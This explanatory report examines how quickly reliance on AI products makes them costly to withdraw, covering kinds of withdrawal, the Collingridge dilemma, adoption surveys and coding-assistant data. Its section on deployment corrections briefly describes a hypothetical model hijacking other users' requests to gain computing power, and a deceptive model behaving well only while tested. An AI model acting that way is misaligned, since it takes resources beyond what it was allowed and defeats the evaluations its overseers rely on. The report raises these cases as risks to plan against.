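# How quickly dependence on AI products makes them costly to withdraw

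## What withdrawing an AI product means, and what makes it costly

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, in November 2022 and took it down three days later because it made things up. Hardly anyone had built anything on it by then (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment corrections*, 2023), so removing it did little damage.

Withdrawing an AI product means ending or suspending access to a product, model or capability that people already use. Most products last much longer than Galactica did. Since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, people, firms and public bodies have built AI products into their work, software and private lives, and the longer a product stays in use, the more they may have to undo when it is withdrawn. Nobody has settled how soon after release a widely used model becomes too costly or too unpopular for its maker or a government to switch off,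 or how much the answer changes when another model can replace it.

### Five kinds of withdrawal

The phrase "switching off an AI" covers at least five different acts. They differ mostly in what the user still has the next morning.

The mildest form of withdrawal is rolling back an update. The provider restores an earlier version of the product, and users lose whatever the update added. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that learns someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps safety-critical customers on the current model and moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it has a fix.

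A model version is a fixed release with its own identifier, which software uses to call it. To retire a version, the provider first announces that service will end (the deprecation) and later stops answering requests (the shutdown). Users have the time in between to move, usually to a newer version from the same company.

A provider that suspends a model withdraws it with little or no notice, often without knowing for how long. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all customers. Anthropic said its other models would stay available, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

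Excluding a provider removes all of one company's products for one group of users, as when the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026. Those users can still buy from other companies, and the provider's remaining customers may not notice.

Halting a capability everywhere would require all providers to stop offering it, leaving users no competitor to turn to. One scenario in *Deployment corrections* suggests how this might happen. A developer discovers that its model has been hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power for itself. It shuts the model down, then presses the whole industry to agree that no existing model trained with more than 70% of the computation used for that model may have internet access until someone has designed a test for such behaviour. Such an agreement would still leave out open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. O'Brien and colleagues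 exclude these models from their paper because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable.

### How a hosted model reaches its users

Most of the strongest models are hosted, meaning they run on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and users send requests over the internet. Users can reach a hosted model by several routes, and the route strongly affects who is harmed when the model is withdrawn.

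The simplest case is the developer's own chat app. A person types a question, and the developer decides which model answers it. If the developer withdraws that model, it can substitute another in the same app, and the person can also open a rival's app in another tab.

Software uses a model through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a request that names a model version and receives the answer in a form it can process. When the provider shuts that version down, these requests fail until an engineer changes the program or a second model takes over automatically.

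Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models as well as storage and computing power. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, it started with its own apps and developer platform. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was to follow "as quickly as possible", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). How long a customer went without the model could therefore depend on where the customer had bought access.

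Finally, there are third-party products, where another company has built a model into its own product, such as an office messaging service or a tutoring program for schools. A pupil using the tutoring program may not know whose model it runs on, and she can't switch it to another model herself. She has to wait for the company that made the program to do so. Withdrawing one model can break many products that its developer has never looked at closely.

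The chain also makes it harder to withdraw a model from only some people. A developer knows its paying customers but, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, has more trouble identifying the people who use those customers' apps. Some partners may run their own copies of the model, in which case the developer needs a contract that requires them to follow its decision to withdraw the model.

### Adoption and dependence

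Adoption means use, which can be measured in users, firms, tasks or money spent. Dependence is harder to observe. A user depends on a product when losing it would leave them worse off than they were before adopting it, because their skills, staff, software or habits have changed in the meantime.

Two imaginary translation agencies each used to finish 100 pages a day. Every translator at both now uses a language model all day and works 60% faster. The first agency kept all its staff and finishes 160 pages a day. If it loses the model, it may lose customers who had got used to the speed, but it can still do the 100 pages a day it did before. The second agency used the gain to let a third of its translators go, and finishes about 107 pages a day. If it loses the model, it drops to about 67 pages and has to find and train new translators to get back to 100.

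Everyone in both agencies uses the model, but only the second agency depends on it heavily. Counting users or hours of use would not show this difference. Conversely, a product with a few hundred users may be so built into a hospital's software that losing it stops the work.

### Three parts of the cost

It helps to split what a withdrawal costs into three parts:

cost of withdrawal = (interruption loss per day × days until a replacement works) + migration cost + lasting loss

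Interruption loss is what users lose each day while they have no working replacement. The first translation agency loses 60 pages a day. Migration cost is the one-off cost of moving to a new model, which includes rewriting the instructions that worked with the old one, testing the new model's output and retraining staff. Lasting loss is what no replacement can restore. For example, if the agency paid for a fine-tune, a version of the model trained further on the agency's past translations, it cannot move that training to a different base model. Lasting loss also includes the loss of a chatbot persona that someone has grown attached to, and of skills that people no longer have.

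Different precautions reduce different parts of the cost of withdrawal. A fallback, meaning a second model or a manual procedure ready for use, reduces the number of days in the formula. Multi-homing, or using several providers at once for the same kind of work, incurs much of the migration cost in advance. Neither does much to reduce the lasting loss.

An available replacement may also be unsuitable. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a substitute with a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which would cause any request longer than the window to fail. If a halt covered every provider, the disruption could last indefinitely. Users would have to return to weaker models or to working by hand, and how much they lost would depend on how much of their old way of working they had kept.

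### The Collingridge dilemma

All three parts tend to be small in the first weeks of a product's life, when few people have reason to want it gone. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people need to know that the harms exist or are coming, and they need to be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

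Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Several decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard.

Collingridge calls what happens in between entrenchment. Other technologies adjust to the new one, so anyone who wants to change it has to change them too. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, compare the result to a train on a track. The spread that builds this dependence also reveals the technology's harms, because its effects only become evident as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*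 notes in restating the dilemma.

Collingridge had little faith in prediction, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost", which for an AI product is close to the cost of withdrawal. He also recommended keeping several technical options open rather than relying on one. When nobody can know the control cost in advance, his advice was to choose options with low fixed costs.

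Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, nobody can tell how much of it to buy. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy thought most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. An electric car in 1990 was new in a sense, but its effects were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. Liebert and Schmidt worry that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, could put an end to new technologies altogether. They also remark that he is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. For AI products, that vagueness matters more than the other objections, because the question is how soon they become costly to withdraw.

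Hosted models only partly fit Collingridge's account. He studied technologies such as nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, which take years to build and tie up a lot of capital. A provider can cut off a hosted model within a day, so if withdrawing it is still hard, the difficulty must come from what users have done with it, or from the income and reputation the provider would lose.

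### "Deployment Corrections" and the case for a way back

Researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI also care about withdrawal, because they expect tests before release to miss some problems. *Deployment corrections*, a paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives several reasons to expect this. The tests are immature. Some dangers only appear once a model meets other systems, or people with bad intentions, outside the laboratory, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A model can also become more dangerous after release, as users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools.

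If a developer can withdraw a model, it can reverse a wrong decision to release it. At a US Senate hearing in 2023, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal discussed ways of recalling dangerous models from the market.

O'Brien and colleagues then raised the concern that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more products came to depend on it. As more people adopt a model, and use it for more sensitive work, a shutdown does more damage downstream. It can break applications and drive customers to a competitor, and in some industries people may die. Customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators will press the developer to keep the model running. A cautious company also has to consider that it may lose business to a less cautious rival.

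This was thin evidence. They contrasted the situation they feared with two early removals, Galactica and the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft pulled in 2016 after 16 hours because of its toxic output. Both cases support the claim that developers will withdraw a model when little depends on it, but neither shows a developer failing to withdraw one because much depended on it.

Their remedy was to give developers something short of full shutdown. A "deployment correction" is any restriction on a model already in use, and they sorted the possibilities into five groups:

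- restrictions on particular users;
- limits on how often people can use the model;
- limits on its capabilities or features, such as a filter on its output;
- bans on certain uses;
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

Developers can combine these. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted the scheme as one of several layers of defence, and stressed that it works only if the developer has set thresholds for action and logs what its models do.

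Much of the rest of the proposal aims to lower the cost of withdrawal in advance. Developers would agree on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write them into contracts with safety-critical customers. They would exempt emergencies from their promises of uninterrupted service, so that they are not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. They would settle refund terms beforehand. The proposal also suggests that companies might pool the losses from a forced withdrawal, as shipowners do in mutual insurance clubs.

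The weak spot is the allowlist, a list of essential customers who keep their access when everyone else loses it. It prevents the users who depend most on the model from losing access, but leaves them using a model the developer no longer trusts. In the hijacked-requests scenario, an automatic limit closes the model to everyone except essential users, who still get answers unrelated to their questions about 15% of the time. In another scenario, the company considers an allowlist but rejects it because attackers could break into the exempted accounts.

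O'Brien and colleagues conceded that contracts also have limits, because a customer can promise to maintain a fallback and then fail to build one that works. They left it to further research to determine what concrete harm withdrawing a model would cause and which downstream users would be most at risk.

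## How fast people and firms took up AI products after 2022

How soon a product becomes costly to withdraw depends partly on how soon people take it up, and people took up ChatGPT quickly. OpenAI released it on November 30, 2022, and announced a million users five days later. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

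### ChatGPT's weekly users

OpenAI has published a count of weekly users every few months. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), collected them, and the main steps are these:

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| August 2024 | 200 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million |
| July 2025 | about 700 million |
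| February 2026 | over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | over 1 billion |
| Autumn 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told Kantrowitz in the interview *OpenAI* that the last 200 million users arrived in about 60 days. All of these figures come from OpenAI, which hasn't always counted the same thing. In June 2026 it announced a billion *monthly* users, which is easier to reach than a billion weekly users, before going back to weekly figures.

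A count of weekly users includes both people who ask for one recipe and people who work with the product all day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of what people do with it. The researchers, most of whom worked for OpenAI, used automated tools to classify a sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The study covers only consumer plans, and people presumably do more of their work on business plans. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% of the total to more than 70%. Nearly 80% of conversations were for practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, about half of all messages asked for information or advice, while 40% asked the model to produce something, such as a draft or a plan.

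eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document* (2025) reports in its summary of the study that users were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day. With 700 million weekly users, that averages between three and four messages per user per day. The typical user probably sent fewer, since a small number of very heavy users can greatly raise the average.

Most of this use looks easy to replace. Someone who wants advice on a rash or a cover letter can ask a rival chatbot or go back to a search engine. Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT now handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, which is a large change in habits, but Google remains available.

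The same user count will soon cover more involved uses of AI. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that run all the time, watch a user's email and calendar, and act without being asked. Mediasat reports that, with permission, a dot can sign in to websites and pay for things, though the user confirms each payment. A user who lost a dot would have to work out which chores it had been doing and take them over again.

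### Surveys of American workers

Much of the evidence on AI use at work comes from the economists Alexander Bick of the St. Louis Fed, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard. Since August 2024 they have used a nationally representative online survey to ask Americans aged 18 to 64 about generative AI.

Personal computers took three years to reach 20% of people, while generative AI reached nearly 40% in two, according to VentureBeat. This lead came from use at home. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that at work, generative AI had spread about as fast as the PC, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

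They attribute the difference at home to portability and cost. A family in the early 1980s had to buy a computer and find a place for it, whereas anyone with a phone could open ChatGPT for free. These same factors make the comparison a poor guide to dependence. People who have paid for a machine and for software that runs only on it have something to lose if they give it up. Free accounts that take a minute to open can spread much faster without tying their owners to anything.

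Adoption kept rising after that. The share of adults who use generative AI for any purpose went from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, in Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. Among people with jobs, the share who use it for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% over the same period, in their series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. (An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gave lower figures for August 2024, 39.4% and 28.0%, so small differences between editions shouldn't carry much weight.)

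These numbers are for the United States and don't represent the world. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) documents large gaps in adoption between the United States and Europe, and between European countries. Withdrawing the same model on the same day could therefore do much more damage in one country than in another.

How often people use a product matters at least as much as whether they use it. The polling company Gallup asks American workers how often they use AI in their jobs, with answers ranging from "daily" to "never". In 2023, 21% used it at least a few times a year, according to Fortune (2026). By February 2026 that had reached 50%, as The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* reports, but only 28% used it a few times a week or more, including 13% who used it daily. The other 22% used it less than a few times a week.

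Even estimates of daily use differ. A SurveyMonkey (2026) survey with the broadcaster CNBC found that 30% of workers used AI every day in the third quarter of 2026. Daily use may have jumped since February, when the figure was 13%, but probably not by that much, so much of the gap must come from who answered and how each company worded the question.

### From an adoption rate to working hours

The figures from Bick and colleagues can be used to check whether about half of the country's work is now done with generative AI, as readers could easily conclude from the statistic that 45% of workers use it.

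The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* publishes survey results for the second quarter of 2026. About 45% of employed Americans said they used generative AI for their jobs, and 39% had used it in the past week. Workers used AI for 6.3% of all working hours. If everyone worked 40 hours a week, those who had used it in the past week would have spent an average of about six and a half hours working with it.

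The 6.3% figure is less precise than it looks. Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* that they ask people how many days they used AI and for how long on those days, and people answer in ranges. If a woman who works five days a week says she used it every workday for "15 minutes to 1 hour", her weekly total is between 1.25 and 5 hours, and they use the midpoint, a little over three. The ranges are so wide that an early estimate for the whole workforce ran from 1% to 7% of working hours.

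An hour of AI-assisted work would not necessarily be lost without AI. People who used AI in the past week are also asked how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it, which is close to asking about a withdrawal. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, their answers amount to 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.4% at the end of 2024. Our 100 workers would need 87 more hours between them, or a little over two hours for each of the 39.

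| Second quarter of 2026 | Out of 100 workers, or of their 4,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Use generative AI for work | 45 workers |
| Used it for work last week | 39 workers |
| Hours assisted | 252 hours (6.3%) |
| Extra hours needed without it | 87 hours (2.2%) |

This is a fair first estimate of the interruption loss if *every* generative model became unavailable for a week. It is too high for a single model, because most people would switch to another. It may also be wrong because people were guessing about something they hadn't experienced, and nobody checked their guesses against an actual week without AI.

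The survey would also miss the difference between the two translation agencies. Their translators work 60% faster with a language model, so each would need 24 extra hours to do by hand what they now do in a 40-hour week. Translators at the agency that kept its staff would give the same answer as those at the agency that let a third of its staff go, though the second agency is in much more trouble. The survey wouldn't record the 24 hours either, because its highest answer is "more than 4 additional hours", which groups these translators with somebody who would need five.

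People who already use AI seem to have come to rely on it slightly more. The share of workers who used it in the past week grew by about 39% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and the share of work hours assisted by AI grew by about 54% over roughly the same time. Most of the increase in assisted hours came from new users. Among users, the share of hours assisted rose from about 14% or 15% to 16%.

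### Why counts of firms disagree

Survey estimates of how far AI had spread in American workplaces by the end of 2025 varied widely, as *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows. The Census Bureau's business survey found that about 18% of firms had adopted AI. In a November survey by Bick and colleagues, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. A survey of senior managers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

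All three can be right. For example, eight out of ten firms might have five employees each and not use AI, while the other two have 80 employees each, half of whom use it. Then 20% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it, and 80% of workers work for a firm that has adopted it. Allen thinks such differences in whom a survey samples and what it counts explain most of the disagreement.

He also suspects that managers may not know what their staff do, or may overstate their firm's use of AI because it sounds modern. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* mentions a news report that nearly half of American employees use AI tools their employers have banned. If that is even roughly true, a firm can have users whom it would not report to the Census Bureau and for whom it has certainly not arranged a fallback.

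Adoption figures also depend on what counts as AI. In the managers' survey, 78% of the labour force worked at firms using some kind of AI, but only about 54% worked at firms using large language models. Roughly a quarter of the labour force therefore worked at firms using only other kinds of AI, which would remain in place if every chatbot were withdrawn.

The speed at which firms have adopted AI is also hard to measure. The Census Bureau's adoption rate grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, but the Bureau then changed its method, so a comparison of earlier and later figures would mix changes in firms with changes in the survey. In a survey quoted by Human Progress, 47% of employees said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier. But "integrated" could mean anything from rebuilding a billing system around a model to giving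 employees access to an AI tool.

Licences raise the same doubt. A firm may pay for 1,000 licences, or "seats", while 200 people log in. The number of seats is a good measure of the provider's revenue but a poor measure of how many people would notice a withdrawal. Features that are on by default also make adoption harder to measure. Mediasat notes that dots are on by default for companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan, at no extra charge until mid-January 2027. For now, a company can therefore have agents without anyone there having decided it wanted them.

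### What customers pay

Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, because people tend to stop paying for things they don't use. Companies and journalists often quote a run rate, which scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. A run rate is only as accurate as the figure it starts from, and if a company is growing or shrinking fast, it may not match the company's revenue in any actual year.

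Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because they come from the filing it made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026 for its initial public offering. Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The filing left the space for a run rate blank, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Mediasat puts Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion and, citing OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, puts OpenAI's at $10 billion. Multiplying these figures by four gives annual run rates of $68 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

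The 100 million paying users that OpenAI announced in December include business seats. In February the company had reported over 50 million consumer subscribers and, separately, over 9 million business users, so the comparable total is about 59 million. According to IT之家, earlier figures, such as 15.5 million at the end of 2024, are press estimates.

Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers in November 2026, a small fraction of the number who use ChatGPT each week, yet it earns more than OpenAI. More than 11,900 of its customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in at least $10 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026). At the $20 a month OpenAI charges for its Plus plan, $10 million would buy a year's subscription for more than 41,000 people. Few customers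 have that many people chatting, so much of the money probably goes on heavier use, including coding (which has its own section) and software that calls the model automatically.

Surveys of workers largely miss the calls that software makes to AI models automatically, because no person makes them. Such calls can also grow faster than use by people. ChatGPT took nine months to double its weekly users to 200 million in August 2024. That same summer, the amount of text passing through OpenAI's API doubled in about five weeks, after the company released a cheaper model, according to an OpenAI executive's post quoted by Willison (2024). But this growth doesn't prove dependence, because a customer who moves a program to a model for its low price may later move it to a cheaper one.

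Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that customers depend on its products but could still switch. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that for every $100 customers had spent a year earlier, the same group was now spending about $900, even after accounting for those who had cut back or left. Firms don't usually increase their spending ninefold on something peripheral. In the same filing, however, Anthropic warns investors that customers could switch to cheaper or open-source models.

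### Shallow use and the heavy minority

One could object, based on these surveys, that people could give up most of their AI use without much pain. Bick and colleagues themselves describe adoption as "widespread but shallow" in Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations, and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by more than half of the people who do them, and no task is above 70%. If most people who do a task do it without AI, then the knowledge of how to do it that way still exists, often among close coworkers.

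That argument is strong for the average worker but weaker for the workers who saved the most time, and there are enough of them to matter. In late 2024, 27 workers in 100 had used generative AI for work in the past week, and about a fifth of these weekly users said it had saved them four hours or more, according to ITIF (2025), a think tank reporting the St. Louis Fed's results. On the 40-hour assumption used above, those five or six people accounted for at least 22 of the 56 hours that all 100 workers had saved, which the average of half an hour per worker doesn't show.

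AI use is also concentrated in certain occupations. It reaches 87% among computer and information research scientists and 85% among information security analysts, compared with 5% among people who look after animals. A withdrawal that barely affected the economy as a whole could still slow most of a security team at once. In the occupations with the highest adoption, nearly everyone uses AI but for different parts of the job, so a withdrawal would interrupt different tasks for different people.

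Some workers use AI for far more tasks than colleagues who do similar work, and age, education and sex account for little of the difference. Experience seems to matter more. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which Bick and colleagues take as a sign that learning to use it in one place makes it easier to use in another. But keen people may simply have started earlier, and six months is not a measured threshold. If Bick and colleagues are right, existing users will use AI for more tasks without raising the headline adoption rate. Much of what they learn should carry over to a rival's model, so they would depend more on having some AI than on having a particular one.

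## Coding assistants and the share of code written by AI

Software developers use AI far more than most workers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026, compared with 13% to 30% in the surveys of all American workers. Developers also keep a dated record of every change they make to a program, so researchers can compare a developer's output before and after they took up AI, rather than rely on the developer's guess.

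### From finishing lines to making whole changes

A developer writes code in an editor and saves related changes together as a commit. When she finishes a piece of work, she opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to read her changes and merge them into the main program. The team periodically packages the program for users as a release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how AI tools have taken over more of these stages since 2022.

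GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next few lines as developers typed. They stopped typing out routine code but still decided what each line should do, so losing the tool would mostly have meant more typing.

Developers could ask chatbots to explain unfamiliar code, find the cause of an error or write a short piece of new code, so they no longer had to do all of this themselves. They still copied the new code into the program by hand, so they at least saw what went in. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT took away a tool of this kind.

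Coding agents, which spread from early 2025, work directly in the codebase. A developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if the tests fail. The developer watches, corrects and approves the agent's work instead of writing most of the code herself.

In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works unsupervised. A developer assigns it a task as she would to a colleague, and it returns a finished pull request. She still chooses the tasks, checks the results and decides what to release. Products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work with or without supervision, so the distinction depends mostly on how closely the developer watches.

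A developer who loses autocomplete halfway through a job can carry on from the line she was writing, but one who loses an unsupervised agent may first have to figure out how the half-finished change is supposed to work.

### Who counts AI-written code, and how

AI generated 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described this code as AI-generated and approved by engineers. That description does not specify whether Google counts characters, lines or whole changes, or how it treats code that an engineer rewrote.

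Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Fortune (2026) quotes a range of 70% to 90% from an Anthropic spokesperson in January, and a figure of about 30% for Microsoft from April 2025. Both companies sell coding tools, so high figures are good advertising, and outsiders can't check them.

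Daniotti et al. (2026) made an independent estimate by training a program to recognise AI-written code. They trained it on pairs of similar functions (self-contained blocks of code), one written by a person and one by AI. Most of the human-written functions dated from 2018, before capable language models existed. To create the AI-written ones, one model described each human-written function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. Given one function of each kind, the program would rank the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

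Researchers ran a detector of AI-written code on 5 million Python functions from public GitHub projects. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the functions by American developers, 23% or 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. (The 2025 preprint, *Who is using AI to code?*, used a different sample and gave 30.1% for the United States.) The American figure is close to Google's own figure for that autumn, which suggests that Google wasn't exaggerating wildly then. The data end before agents spread, so they can't confirm the much higher figures reported since.

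Other researchers count pull requests. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests carried a "created by AI" label at the company that He and colleagues studied. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in only 17% of pull requests in the public projects of 224 organisations working on AI. Developers can use AI without leaving a trace, so the true share must be higher.

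| Where and when | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| American developers on GitHub, end of 2024 | 29% | Python functions that a classifier attributes to AI |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code, by the company's own count |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80% | Merged code, by the company's own count |
| The company in He and colleagues, April 2026 | about 90% | Pull requests that the company labels as AI-created |
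| Public projects of 224 organisations, 2026 study | 17% | Pull requests with visible traces of AI |

### Why a share of code is not a share of work

A hypothetical developer used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 30 deciding what to build, testing, reviewing and talking to colleagues. AI now writes 80% of her code. Without it, she would need about 8 extra hours, or 20% of her week, to produce the same code.

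Much AI-written code also replaces no human work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have done it, so without Claude the errors would have remained.

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic suspects even that is somewhat high.

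The gap is even wider in the GitHub data, where Daniotti et al. estimate that a developer who goes from using no AI to having it write 29% of her code makes only 3.6% more commits. Errors in detecting AI code probably push that estimate down. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers, yet only senior developers showed a significant increase in output. At least in 2024, then, the developers who used AI for the largest share of their code were not the ones who would have lost the most output without it.

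### How much output would go with the tools

A study by He and colleagues examined a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

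Part of that increase may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for whatever else happened in the same month. This gave a more conservative estimate of 1.46 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But they chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the company paid for as much as they wanted, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

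Demirer and colleagues studied how much of the added work reaches users. They matched over 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With autocomplete and both kinds of agent, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew but total use of new apps did not.

A gain of 100% disappears with a loss of 50%, so these figures look smaller when turned into losses:

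| Measure | Rise with AI | Fall if the rise were exactly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (Demirer and colleagues) | 180% | 64% |
| Pull requests per developer, raw (He and colleagues) | 109% | 52% |
| Projects (Demirer and colleagues) | 50% | 33% |
| Pull requests per developer, cautious (He and colleagues) | 46% | 32% |
| Releases (Demirer and colleagues) | 30% | 23% |

The falls are calculated from the rises that the researchers measured. The calculation assumes that every AI tool is withdrawn at once and that developers immediately return to their old pace. An app's users would notice the loss of a quarter of its releases more than the loss of two thirds of the commits behind them. The marketplaces also exclude software that firms write for their own use, where a delayed fix might do more harm than a missing app.

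Losing one tool is much easier when others remain. The company in He and colleagues' study dropped the coding tool Cursor in February 2026, after Claude Code had become dominant there, and still nearly doubled its output two months later.

How well a replacement would work depends partly on where the gains come from. He and colleagues found that the gains grew as developers used AI more, which suggests that developers were learning skills they could take to a rival's tool. Demirer and colleagues attribute more of the gains to the models. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain declined and levelled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 that November. If they are right, developers forced back to an older model would lose part of the gain even if they all still had an agent. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of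 better models in their own data, because each new model arrived while use was rising anyway.

### Developers who would not give up AI for a trial

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found developers reluctant to work without AI when it tried to measure how much time AI saves them. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

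The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. The trial covered more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones took 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small slowdown.

By February 2026, METR no longer trusted these results (METR, 2026). More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helped most, so METR believes the results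 underestimate the time saved. It is now considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing.

The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* presents this as a general refusal, which goes too far. METR gives no figure for how many developers declined, and it thinks the problem affected a minority of developers and tasks. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Those who took part did many tasks by hand, so they were clearly still *able* to work without AI. (Whether that ability fades is a question for experiments on how people form skills.)

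Developers may also be wrong about how much they would lose. METR's first trial found that their estimates of the time saved can be quite unreliable. METR's experience is therefore better evidence that a withdrawal would be unpopular than that it would be costly. It also shows how quickly developers can come to oppose a withdrawal, since Claude Code had been available for only a year when METR published its account. But the later trial ruled out all AI tools together, so it can't show how developers would feel about losing just one.

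### Why going back would take longer than starting

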